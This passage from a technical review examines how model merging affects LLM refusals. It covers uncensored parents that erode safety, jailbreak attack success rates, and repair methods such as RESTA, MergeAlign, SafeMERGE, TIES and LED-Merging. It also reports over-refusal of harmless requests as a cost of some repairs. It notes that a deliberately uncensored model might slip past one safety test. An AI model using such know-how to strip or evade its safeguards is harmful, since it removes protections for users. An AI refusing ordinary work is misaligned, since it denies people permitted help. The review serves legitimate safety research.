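| Mistral, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

On Qwen and Llama, the uncensored parent steadily eroded refusals, up to 61% and 54% respectively when averaged over the four methods. The rise on Qwen was roughly proportional to the coefficient, but on Llama the first fifth of the task vector added about 1 point and the last fifth added 15, which looks more like the threshold example.

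On Mistral, the maths parent did as much damage as the uncensored one, and most of that damage had appeared by a coefficient of 0.4. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect of a harmless skill depends on how firmly the base refuses. That is plausible, but Mistral is the only weakly aligned base in the grid. Harmless training also had mixed effects on Qwen. A parent trained on code raised the rate slightly, from the base's 20% to 24%, while one trained on general instructions raised it to 28%.

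The four methods gave nearly the same results, within 3.5 points of one another, and Ma and colleagues infer that the task vector matters, not the merging algorithm. That agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because methods such as sign voting are meant to settle conflicts between several task vectors, and each merge here has only one. At a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic returns the second parent, so the last column shows how each second parent behaved before merging. The smaller coefficients mostly dilute that behavior. With only one task vector per merge, the grid can't show whether several harmless task vectors would do more damage together than apart. Earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues, which Ma and colleagues cite, reports that merging skill models into an aligned one can make it less safe.

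The maths merges on Qwen and Llama score as much as 11 points safer than their bases, but largely because of a scoring artefact that Ma and colleagues found when they examined the responses. Some of the 400 prompts ask for copyrighted text, and the benchmark's official check for these compares the response with the original work. Ma and colleagues had instead used their two general judges, which labelled 21% of the copyright responses as harmful. When they ran the official check on the bases and the maths merges, it flagged none, which means that much of the apparent gain was a fall in false alarms. The maths parent probably had little effect on the fixed-prompt refusals of these two bases.

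### Equal on fixed prompts, unequal under attack

Ma and colleagues also ran jailbreak attacks on 50 of the prompts, chosen at random. Qwen and Llama had looked equally safe before, but the first attack affected Qwen more. It raised the rate for base Qwen from 24% to 48% and for its maths merge (coefficient 0.6) from 10% to 28%. For Llama, the base rose from 20% to 22% and the merge from 6% to 12%. Mistral stayed at 50%. Averaged over each base model and its three maths merges, the rise was 20 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama, while Mistral showed no rise. Ma and colleagues therefore dropped their plan to report one gap for all merged models.

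They tried a second, stronger attack on three more bases. The table compares each base with its maths merge at a coefficient of 0.6, again by attack success rate in percent.

| Base | Fixed prompts, base | Fixed prompts, merge | Second attack, base | Second attack, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
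| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Gemma was the safest of the six bases on fixed prompts, yet under attack it gave harmful answers to nearly two-thirds of the prompts even before any merging. Llama's maths merges did so for only 22% to 24% under the same attack. Much of the merged model's weakness therefore came from its base, as did its refusals. The larger Qwen may be an exception, since its merge was 16 points worse than its base, but with 50 prompts that is a difference of only eight responses.

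Merging with an uncensored parent could still make a robust base model more dangerous. Phi-4-mini merged with such a parent reached 72% under the second attack, compared with 16% for the base alone.

A developer who screens a merged model only with a fixed list of prompts would have approved the Gemma merge. The developer also needs to test the base model under the same attack to tell whether a weakness was inherited or introduced by the merge.

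### Blending a model with its safer original

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a safety-tuned model's refusals. Ma and colleagues propose removing, before merging, the part of a task vector that affects refusals. A cruder repair is to shrink the whole task vector, which doesn't require identifying that part.

Averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier version began as a way to preserve abilities other than refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, can make it lose skills. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared several remedies, and averaging the weights from before and after that training gave the best trade-off between alignment and forgetting.

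Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used the same operation to bring back safety. Their base is the safety-tuned original, and the blend is

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\tau$$

This method again scales one task vector by a coefficient below 1. The experiment covered three chat models, each fine-tuned on four harmless tasks with three random seeds per task, and coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. The coefficient for each task was chosen by its validation score on that task, without regard to safety. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Harmful answers are measured as the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions.

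| Task | Task score: original | Fine-tuned | Blend | Harmful answers (%): original | Fine-tuned | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The blended models scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned models on all four tasks. This fits the finding in *DisTaC* that a somewhat smaller task vector performed as well as a full one. The medical and tool scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, which is a weak test of medical advice. Blending did not fully restore safety, and the blended models still gave harmful answers two to five times as often as the original model.

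The other two models lost less safety during fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B lost almost none except after training on code, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 5.8%. Blending lowered the rate to 3.0%. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the prompts at the start, 17.9% after training on reasoning and 12.3% after blending. Training on tool use made it slightly safer than the original, but blending removed that improvement.

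On Llama's medical task, two other blending methods produced far more harmful answers than linear interpolation, with nearly the same task scores. The rate was 24.3% with spherical interpolation and 23.4% with random dropping, against 4.1% with linear interpolation. Spherical and linear interpolation give nearly the same weights for such closely related models, so the method itself is unlikely to be the cause. Selecting by task score probably led to a larger coefficient in those runs, since nothing in the selection penalised harmful answers. A developer who picks the coefficient by task score alone could therefore end up with either a low or a high rate of harmful answers.

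Farn and colleagues tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks. Blending a fine-tuned model with its original can restore only the refusals the original had, so it would do little for a base like Mistral, which complies with half of the harmful prompts even before fine-tuning.

### Adding back a safety vector

Shrinking the task vector weakens everything the fine-tuning did. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, leave it whole and add a second vector that stands for safety:

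$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

They call the method RESTA. The safe model is the chat model from before the fine-tuning. To make the unsafe model, they trained that chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removes safety but changes little else. If they had used the raw pretrained model as the unsafe one, the difference between the two models would also have contained everything the chat model had learned about being helpful.

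If fine-tuning subtracts $c$ times the safety vector as a side effect, adding back $\gamma$ times that vector leaves a deficit of $(c-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$. The repair is therefore exact when $\gamma = c$, too weak when $\gamma$ is smaller and excessive when it is larger. Nobody knows $c$ in advance, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, covering Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and maths. On their own test of 550 harmful questions, the original model gave harmful answers to 2.2%. Full fine-tuning raised this to 22.2% on average, and adding the safety vector reduced it to 4.7%. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters raised it to 33.6%, and the vector reduced it to 13.2%. HarmfulQA is a fairer check, because the 100 questions used to build the vector came from the researchers' own test. On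 HarmfulQA, full fine-tuning raised the rate from 1.5% to 10.6%, and the vector brought it back to 1.5%.

The repair also worked in Vietnamese, but less completely. Harmful answers fell from 45.5% to 24.1% after full fine-tuning, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that performance on the new tasks fell only slightly, by an average of 2.41% with adapters and 0.47% with full fine-tuning. The share of programming problems solved fell from 15.9% to 14.6% with an adapter, for example, while the maths score stayed at 26.4%. A later method, *LSSF* (2026), adds only a low-rank part of the safety vector.

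### An alignment vector for medical and financial models

Some specialist models never had safety tuning, because their developers trained them from the raw pretrained model. There is then no safer original to go back to, but there may be a safer sibling. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, use it in a method called MergeAlign:

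$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{raw}} + \tau_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{\text{align}}$$

MergeAlign adds two task vectors to the base Llama-3-8B, which has no safety tuning. The domain vector comes from a medical or financial model and the alignment vector from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only the alignment vector contains the refusals, so plain averaging would dilute them. MergeAlign avoids this by giving both vectors a coefficient of 1.

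The safety columns show the percentage of responses that a judge model labelled safe, on 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Each medical or financial score is an average over five benchmarks.

| Model | Medical score | Safe, medical model | Financial score | Safe, financial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Llama-3-8B | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
| Domain parent | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
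| Instruct parent | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Child, MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |
| Child, spherical interpolation | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| Domain parent after preference tuning | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |

The MergeAlign children are about as safe as the instruct parent, and their average domain scores drop by less than half a point. Some scores on individual benchmarks changed more. The financial child dropped from 74.4 to 67.6 on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and gained almost 9 points on another benchmark.

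The preference tuning in the last row is a weak baseline. It used a low-rank adapter and 7,000 public examples, whereas the instruct parent contains all of Meta's own safety tuning. When Thakkar and colleagues instead tuned every weight of the medical model, it gave safe answers to 89.6% of the prompts in another test, BeaverTails, compared with 99.7% for MergeAlign. But even the raw model scored 70.9% on BeaverTails, so that test separates safe models from unsafe ones less clearly.

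Thakkar and colleagues also tried smaller coefficients and found that 1 worked best for both vectors. Their spherical interpolations of the medical model give a rough measure of dilution. The child gave safe answers to 88.5% of the prompts with a weight of 0.7 on the instruct parent, and to 79.4% with a weight of 0.3. The domain parent alone scores 29.7%, so the second child would have scored only about 50% if safety had fallen in proportion to the weight. With 30% of the alignment vector, it kept roughly 70% of the safety gain.

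When Thakkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5 models, the method made a code model safer with little effect on its coding, but it failed on maths. The merged maths model was worse at maths and less safe than its maths parent. They suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Dropping half of each task vector at random before the merge helped a little. Another possible cause is distance from the base, since Abrantes and colleagues warn that long, divergent training makes models from the same base hard to merge. Ma and colleagues' maths parent, which did not harm Qwen's refusals, was only a light adapter trained for one pass over its data.

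### The price in harmless requests

Farn et al., Bhardwaj et al. and Thakkar et al. all report task scores alongside safety scores, but not how many harmless requests the repaired models refuse. Some of the restored safety may therefore be overcaution.

Chhabra and colleagues measured this for two other repairs by giving 1,000 ordinary instructions to five fine-tuned models before and after each repair. SafeMERGE, which blends only selected layers with those of a safety-tuned model, raised the refusal rate on these harmless instructions by 11 to 19 percentage points, 15 on average. Their own method, SPECTRA, raised it by 0.2 points on average and 1.3 at most.

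SPECTRA doesn't average models. It changes a weight matrix $W$ in the fine-tuned model to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\tilde{W}$$

Here $r$ is the refusal direction of the safer original, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\tilde{W}$ is the part of $W$ that is most active on harmful prompts. Harmless prompts hardly activate that part, so the edit has little effect on them. Harmful answers to finance questions fell from 71.8% to 7.0% in a financial version of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% in a financial version of Llama-2.

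The developers of one of the two methods made this comparison, and they tuned that method's settings separately for each model. Ordinary instructions are also an easier test of overcaution than the dangerous-sounding ones in XSTest, so a 15-point rise on them is a serious drawback, but a 0.2-point rise is weak evidence of how a model handles borderline requests.

Farn and colleagues' blend is probably less likely to be overcautious than a model with an added safety vector. The blend lies between the original and the fine-tuned model, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to refuse many more harmless requests than the original did. Adding a safety vector with too large a coefficient can make a model more cautious than the original. On one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' four tests, the repaired models gave harmful answers to 0.65% of the questions, compared with 1.5% for the original.

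## Taking single weights or whole layers from one parent

Averaging shrinks every parent's task vector, even at weights that no other parent changed. TIES and DARE, two widely used alternatives, discard part of each task vector before adding up the rest, so that fewer changes conflict. The papers that introduced them tested ordinary skills, not refusals, but the same steps determine whether a safety parent's changes reach the child in full, reduced or not at all.

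### TIES: trim, vote and average

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector, reset the other weights to the base's values, and got about the same performance across eleven tasks. The small changes hardly matter to the model they came from, but in an average they still dilute another parent's large change. Large changes can also cancel if they have opposite signs. This happened even with two parents, and more often with more.

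The trimming step therefore keeps the largest $k$ percent of each task vector and sets the rest to zero. Let $\hat\tau_t$ be the trimmed task vector of parent $t$. For each weight $p$, the parents then vote on a sign:

$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{t} \hat\tau_t^{\,p}\Big)$$

Votes count by size, so one large change can beat two small ones. The last step averages only the changes that have the winning sign:

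$$\tau_m^{\,p} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}^p|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}^p} \hat\tau_t^{\,p}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}^p$ is the set of parents that agree with the vote, and the child is $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\tau_m$. Zeros don't enter the average, so if only one parent made a large change to a weight, TIES doesn't divide that change by the number of parents.

### DARE: drop at random and enlarge the rest

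*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets each change to zero with probability $p$, regardless of its size, and divides the rest by $1-p$. With $p = 0.9$, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size.

This works because a neuron adds up a great many inputs. Suppose fine-tuning changed its incoming weights by $\delta_j$ and the inputs are $x_j$, so that fine-tuning adds $\sum_j \delta_j x_j$ to the total. After DARE, the expected addition is

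$$\sum_j (1-p)\,\frac{\delta_j}{1-p}\,x_j = \sum_j \delta_j x_j$$

On average, nothing changes. A merged model is a single random draw, though, and the variance of that draw is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (\delta_j x_j)^2$$

In the easiest case, with 4,096 equal contributions of the same sign, the typical error at $p = 0.9$ is about 5% of the total. The error is a larger share of the total when contributions partly cancel or when a few large ones dominate.

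Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes fine-tuning made to the weights, and sometimes 99%, with little loss in maths, coding or following instructions. Larger models tolerated more dropping. Rescaling was essential, since dropping even 30% or 40% without it did noticeable harm. DARE also works only when the changes are small. It failed after long further pretraining, which moved weights by about 0.03, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mostly moved them by less than 0.002.

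### Both methods on four weights

The table shows a made-up merge of three parents. Every number is a change from the base model. TIES keeps the larger half of the changes in each task vector, and DARE drops each change with probability 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Maths parent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Code parent | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
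| **Plain average** | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Safety, trimmed | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths, trimmed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Code, trimmed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Winning sign | + | + | + | none |
| **TIES** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Safety, dropped and doubled | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Maths, dropped and doubled | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Code, dropped and doubled | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **DARE, then plain average** | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
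| **DARE, then TIES vote and average** | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Uniform crossover, one draw** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only the safety parent made a large change to weight 1. The average keeps a third of that change, and TIES keeps all of it. The safety parent also made the largest single change to weight 2, but the maths and code parents' combined change in the opposite direction is larger, so TIES discards the safety parent's change and moves the weight in their direction. If refusals depended on weight 2, TIES would be the worse choice.

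The second-to-last row is the combination usually called DARE-TIES. Here it moves weight 1 twice as far as the safety parent's training did, but another random draw could have dropped that change. With only four weights, the result depends heavily on the draw. The method relies on thousands of such errors averaging out.

Uniform crossover also works weight by weight, but it always copies exactly one parent's value. With two parents and a random mask $m$ of ones and zeros, the child is $\theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \tau_A + (1-m) \odot \tau_B$, where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Over many draws, the children average out to the plain average of the parents, so uniform crossover dilutes a safety vector as much as averaging does. DARE draws a separate mask for each parent, so a weight can receive both changes, one or neither, and rescaling makes up for the dropped changes. TIES is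 deterministic. It copies a parent's value where only that parent's change survives, and blends the changes where several agree, as arithmetic crossover would. Unlike M2N2, which uses a split point, none of these three methods keeps neighbouring weights together.

### Five parents, one of them trained to refuse

Kozodoi and colleagues trained five parents at each of three sizes of Qwen 3.5, one each for maths, code, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety. Each parent was a low-rank adapter trained on 10,000 examples. They saved every parent at eight points, ranging from a quarter to five times the amount of training that gave the lowest validation loss. At each point they merged all five and counted refusals on HarmBench. The table gives the refusal rate in percent at the point of lowest validation loss, then the highest rate at any of the eight points.

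| Method | 0.8B: optimum | Highest | 2B: optimum | Highest | 4B: optimum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 30.5 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0 | 23.5 | 37.5 | 45.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 |

The highest rates overstate how well each method works, because each is the best of eight results on the same test. The rates differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests the test used about 200 prompts, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The gap between TIES and averaging is much larger than that, and it appeared at every size and every training length.

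At 4B, training the parents longer raised the TIES child's refusal rate and lowered the averaged child's. The TIES child refused 51.5% of the harmful requests when its parents had a quarter of the optimal training and 68.5% when they had three times the optimum. The averaged child's rate fell from 24.0% at a quarter of the optimum to 6.0% at five times the optimum. Kozodoi and colleagues advise people who use TIES or DARE to train each parent past its optimum, but their refusal figures support this only in part. At 2B, the TIES rate fell from 36.0% at the optimum to 16.5% at three times the optimum, although the DARE-TIES rate rose, and at 0.8B neither method shows a clear trend. They also cite work by Horoi and colleagues on smaller vision and text models, in which overtrained parents made TIES and DARE merges worse.

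They then measured the loss barrier between pairs of parents. The mean barrier grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimum. They infer that the adapters kept the parents close enough to merge, and that the averages failed because of conflicting changes, which TIES filters out. That may be right, and they present the underlying account as a hypothesis, but a moderate barrier doesn't guarantee a good average. The 4B average's maths score fell from 64.8% to 20.3% over the same range of training.

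Kozodoi and colleagues don't report refusal rates for the starting models or for the safety parents on their own, so we can't tell whether 68.5% is nearly all of the safety parent's refusal rate or only part of it, or how much came from the starting model. They didn't measure benign compliance either. The extra refusals also came with weaker skills in the other four areas, where the 4B TIES child averaged 51.1% at the optimum, against 58.2% for task arithmetic.

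### A large refusal vector and a small grading vector

Choudhary and colleagues merged two Gemma-3-1B parents, one fine-tuned to refuse and the other to grade harm. Refusal survived every merging method, but the grading ability nearly disappeared. Accuracy on the four-step harm scale fell from 77.0% to 12.9% with the best method, and to less than 1% with TIES and DARE-TIES. Guessing would score 25% if the four grades were equally common, so the merged models were probably not giving grades at all for most prompts.

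Choudhary and colleagues blame the sizes of the two task vectors, not their directions, which were almost perpendicular. In each layer, the refusal parent's vector was four or five times as long as the grader's. Its length ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 across layers, and the grader's from 0.20 to 0.35. The refusal parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on 9,000.

They argue that trimming, voting and averaging all favour the larger vector, but trimming as Yadav and colleagues define it keeps the same share of every parent's changes, so it favours neither. Voting favours the larger vector because it adds up the sizes of the changes, and the refusal parent won 73.5% of the sign conflicts. Even where the signs agree, the larger change contributes more to the average.

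To test the explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples and repeated all the merges. The share of its weight changes larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. The table shows the results of both runs in percent.

| Model | Grading accuracy, full data | Jailbreaks refused, full data | Grading accuracy, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
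| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| Spherical interpolation | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

DARE-TIES went from the most refusals to the fewest. Its new rate of 29.2% is close to the 28.7% of Gemma before any fine-tuning, and it refused 7.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 7.1% for Gemma. By both measures, the merge had removed the effect of the refusal training. Its grading accuracy of 20.0% was the best of the four children but still below chance.

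Choudhary and colleagues suggest that random dropping removed enough of the smaller refusal changes for some of the grading ability to survive. Rescaling should compensate for that on average, though, and they give only one figure per method, so the result could also be due to chance in a single draw. The refusal vector's size can't be the whole explanation either, because the other three methods failed at grading just as badly after the vector had shrunk. Grading and refusing may compete for the first words of an answer, since a model that begins with an apology has already failed to give a grade.

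The rerun also changed both vector size and refusal strength, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, because the parent trained on less data was already weaker at refusing before the merge. Rescaling the original vectors to equal length would have separated these effects, but they left that for later. They tested only one model of a billion weights, one pair of skills and equal weighting, so larger models may behave differently.

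### Why the method matters in some merges and not in others

The choice of merging method more than doubled the refusal rate in Kozodoi and colleagues' Qwen 3.5 merges, but moved the attack success rate by at most 3.5 points in Ma and colleagues' grid of 120 merges. One explanation is that the refusals in the grid came from the base model, which every method includes in full. In the Qwen 3.5 merges, at least some of them came from one of the five task vectors, where trimming, voting and scaling could all affect them.

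But the grid also differs in adding only one task vector per merge. The half with an uncensored parent helps to separate the two differences. There, the change that affects refusals was in the task vector, yet the methods still agreed. On Qwen at a coefficient of 0.6, all four gave attack success rates between 46.0% and 48.0%. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024), which merges a language model back into a vision-language model, explains that with a single task vector the sign vote does nothing and TIES only trims and scales. So the choice of method has little effect on refusals unless there are several task vectors to reconcile, even when the change that affects refusals is in a task vector.

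Part of the gap in Kozodoi and colleagues' results also comes from how strongly the task vectors are scaled. Averaging multiplies each of the five task vectors by 0.2, while their task arithmetic used a coefficient of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, chosen by a search. Task arithmetic has no trimming or vote, yet at 4B it raised refusals from 25.5% to 42.0% at the optimum, closing more than half of the gap between averaging and TIES. At 0.8B it closed only 2 points of the 13-point gap. Better coefficients can also help without a change of method. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) merged eight parents, one of them for safety, with coefficients that add up to 1. Coefficients fitted to 36 trial merges beat the plain average in all four comparisons, but the score was an average over five areas, and safety counted for only a fifth of it.

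If location were all that mattered, TIES should also protect refusals in other merges where one parent supplies them. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the 120 merges, provide a good test in *LED-Merging*. They started from raw pretrained models, so the refusals came from a chat parent, which they merged with public maths and code models. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench in percent, with their own method, described below, in the last column.

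| Raw base and other parents | Chat parent alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 21.5 | 26.5 | 35.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 21.5 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 21.5 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 20.8 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 54.8 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, maths | 28.3 | 31.8 | 39.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, code | 28.3 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 14.8 |
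| Llama-2-13B, both | 28.3 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 4.0 |

TIES was less safe than task arithmetic in six of the seven merges and equally safe in the other. Kozodoi and colleagues found the opposite order. Task arithmetic adds the chat parent's changes at half size or more, while TIES averages them with other parents' changes of the same sign and drops them if the vote goes to the opposite sign. When the parents are larger and less alike than small adapters, TIES could lose more safety this way than it preserves, but nobody has tested this.

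Whether refusals come from the base or from a parent therefore explains only part of the pattern. The choice of method has fairly little effect on refusals in the base. It does affect refusals that come from one parent as soon as there is a second task vector, and the better method then depends on the coefficients and the relative size of the vectors. None of these experiments tested the role of location directly by moving the refusals from the base to a parent while keeping everything else the same.

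### SafeMERGE: repairing only some layers

A repair can also work on larger units than single weights. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start with a chat model that someone has fine-tuned with an adapter for a new task. They make a second parent by training another adapter on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. Then they go through the adapted weight matrices one by one, and blend in the safe parent only where the fine-tuned one fails a test. (They call these matrices layers, though each layer of the network has two of them.)

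For the test they subtract the raw pretrained model from the chat model in each matrix:

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{raw}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

Multiplying by $C$ keeps mainly the directions in which chat training changed the model most. If $\Delta W_f$ is the change that fine-tuning made, the score is the cosine similarity between that change before and after the multiplication:

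$$\rho = \cos\big(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f\big)$$

If $\rho$ is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, the method replaces the change with a blend of both parents' changes:

$$\Delta W_{\text{child}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

Here $\Delta W_s$ is the safe parent's change, and $\alpha$ was typically 0.7 or 0.8, so even the failing matrices keep most of the new task's change. The method changed 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models. Changing as few as eight made a clear difference.

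The results below are for models fine-tuned on maths problems. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of responses to DirectHarm, a set of direct harmful requests, that a judge model labelled unsafe.

| Model | Maths: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | Harmful answers (%): original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
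| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat model. Restoring lost refusals can't reduce harmful answers below the original's level, so some of the gain must come from the safe parent's extra training. The thresholds come from curves of the same maths and harm tests, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new prompts. Djuhera and colleagues tested no jailbreaks and no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table doesn't include the 15-point rise in refusals of ordinary instructions that Chhabra and colleagues measured.

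The cosine test can't distinguish a change that strengthens the chat training from one that undoes it along the same directions. Reversing the sign of $\Delta W_f$ also reverses $C\,\Delta W_f$, so the score stays the same. The test detects only changes that lie outside the main directions of $V$, although Djuhera and colleagues write that it also catches changes opposed to the safety direction. Fine-tuning on harmless data may mostly produce changes outside those directions, but a model that someone has deliberately uncensored might pass.

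Even so, the cosine test works better than a simpler one based on Euclidean distance. When the researchers used the simpler test on Llama-3.1, the maths score dropped to 42.1 and harmful answers fell only to 17.4%.

TIES did badly here too. When it replaced the linear blend, Qwen-2.5 scored 56.7 on maths, barely above the original model's 54.6, with harmful answers at 15.5%. TIES seems to have removed most of what both parents had learned. The same happened in all the other experiments except the one with Llama-2 on maths. DARE with a linear blend gave almost the same results as the linear blend alone.

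Ma and colleagues reversed the test for uncensored parents. Their version discards a matrix's whole change if too much of it lies along the directions that separate the base from an uncensored copy. In a merge of Qwen2.5-7B with an uncensored model, it dropped the changes in 57 of 339 matrices. The attack success rate fell from 46.0% to 16.5%, slightly below the base's 19.5%, and the maths score stayed the same. When an attacker wrapped the requests in jailbreak templates, the repaired child still gave harmful answers to 74% of them, about as many as the base did. This was an easy case because the uncensored parent and the copy used for the test came from the same editing recipe.

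### LED-Merging: selecting weights by importance

TIES treats a large change as an important one. Ma, Liu and colleagues argue that size is a poor guide to safety and estimate importance from examples instead. For a set of questions and answers $x$ from one area, such as safety, each weight gets the score

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\,\theta \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)\,\big|$$

Each weight's score is the weight multiplied by the slope of the loss, which roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The scores and masks apply to single weights, although their description uses the word "neurons".

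The method computes the scores in both the base and the fine-tuned parent, and elects only weights that rank near the top in both. If two or more parents elect the same weight, it takes that weight away from all of them. The child is then

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, m_i \odot \tau_i$$

where the mask $m_i$ is 1 for the weights that parent $i$ alone elected and 0 elsewhere. A disputed weight goes back to its value in the base, whereas TIES would let the stronger side have it.

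LED-Merging had the lowest attack success rate in every row of the earlier table. The loss in skills varied. On Llama-3, the chat and maths parents solved 81.1% and 79.0% of the GSM8K maths problems, but their LED-Merging child solved only 49.9%. Task arithmetic and TIES did only slightly better there, at 54.6% and 55.4%.

Removing disputed weights from all the parents had the largest effect. On Mistral, this step lowered the attack success rate from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also lowered the maths score from 72.9% to 50.3%. The maths parent alone had scored 75.4% and the chat parent 50.2%, so the step removed almost all the maths ability the merged model had gained from the maths parent.

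It is also strange that the Mistral child was much safer than either parent, whose attack success rates were 54.8% and 46.0%, because the method resets disputed weights to the values of a raw model that never had safety tuning. In another set of Mistral runs, the attack success rate was lowest, at 7.75%, when the method could choose from only the top tenth of the chat parent's weights. If the chat parent's weight changes caused the refusals, keeping fewer of them should have made the child less safe.

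The researchers attribute the child's safety to a better choice of safety weights. But the child may instead have become worse at answering anything, or may refuse too much, and they didn't measure how often it refuses harmless requests. With Model Stock, a rival method, the merge of the Llama-2 chat and code parents could no longer follow instructions. It repeated its prompt template and added a confused reply, which produced a very low attack success rate, so the researchers left its safety scores out of their comparison. LED-Merging's children still solve maths and coding problems, so they aren't that badly broken, but counting the harmless requests they refuse would show how much of their safety comes from refusing too much.

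## Mutation: random changes, further training and the safety basin

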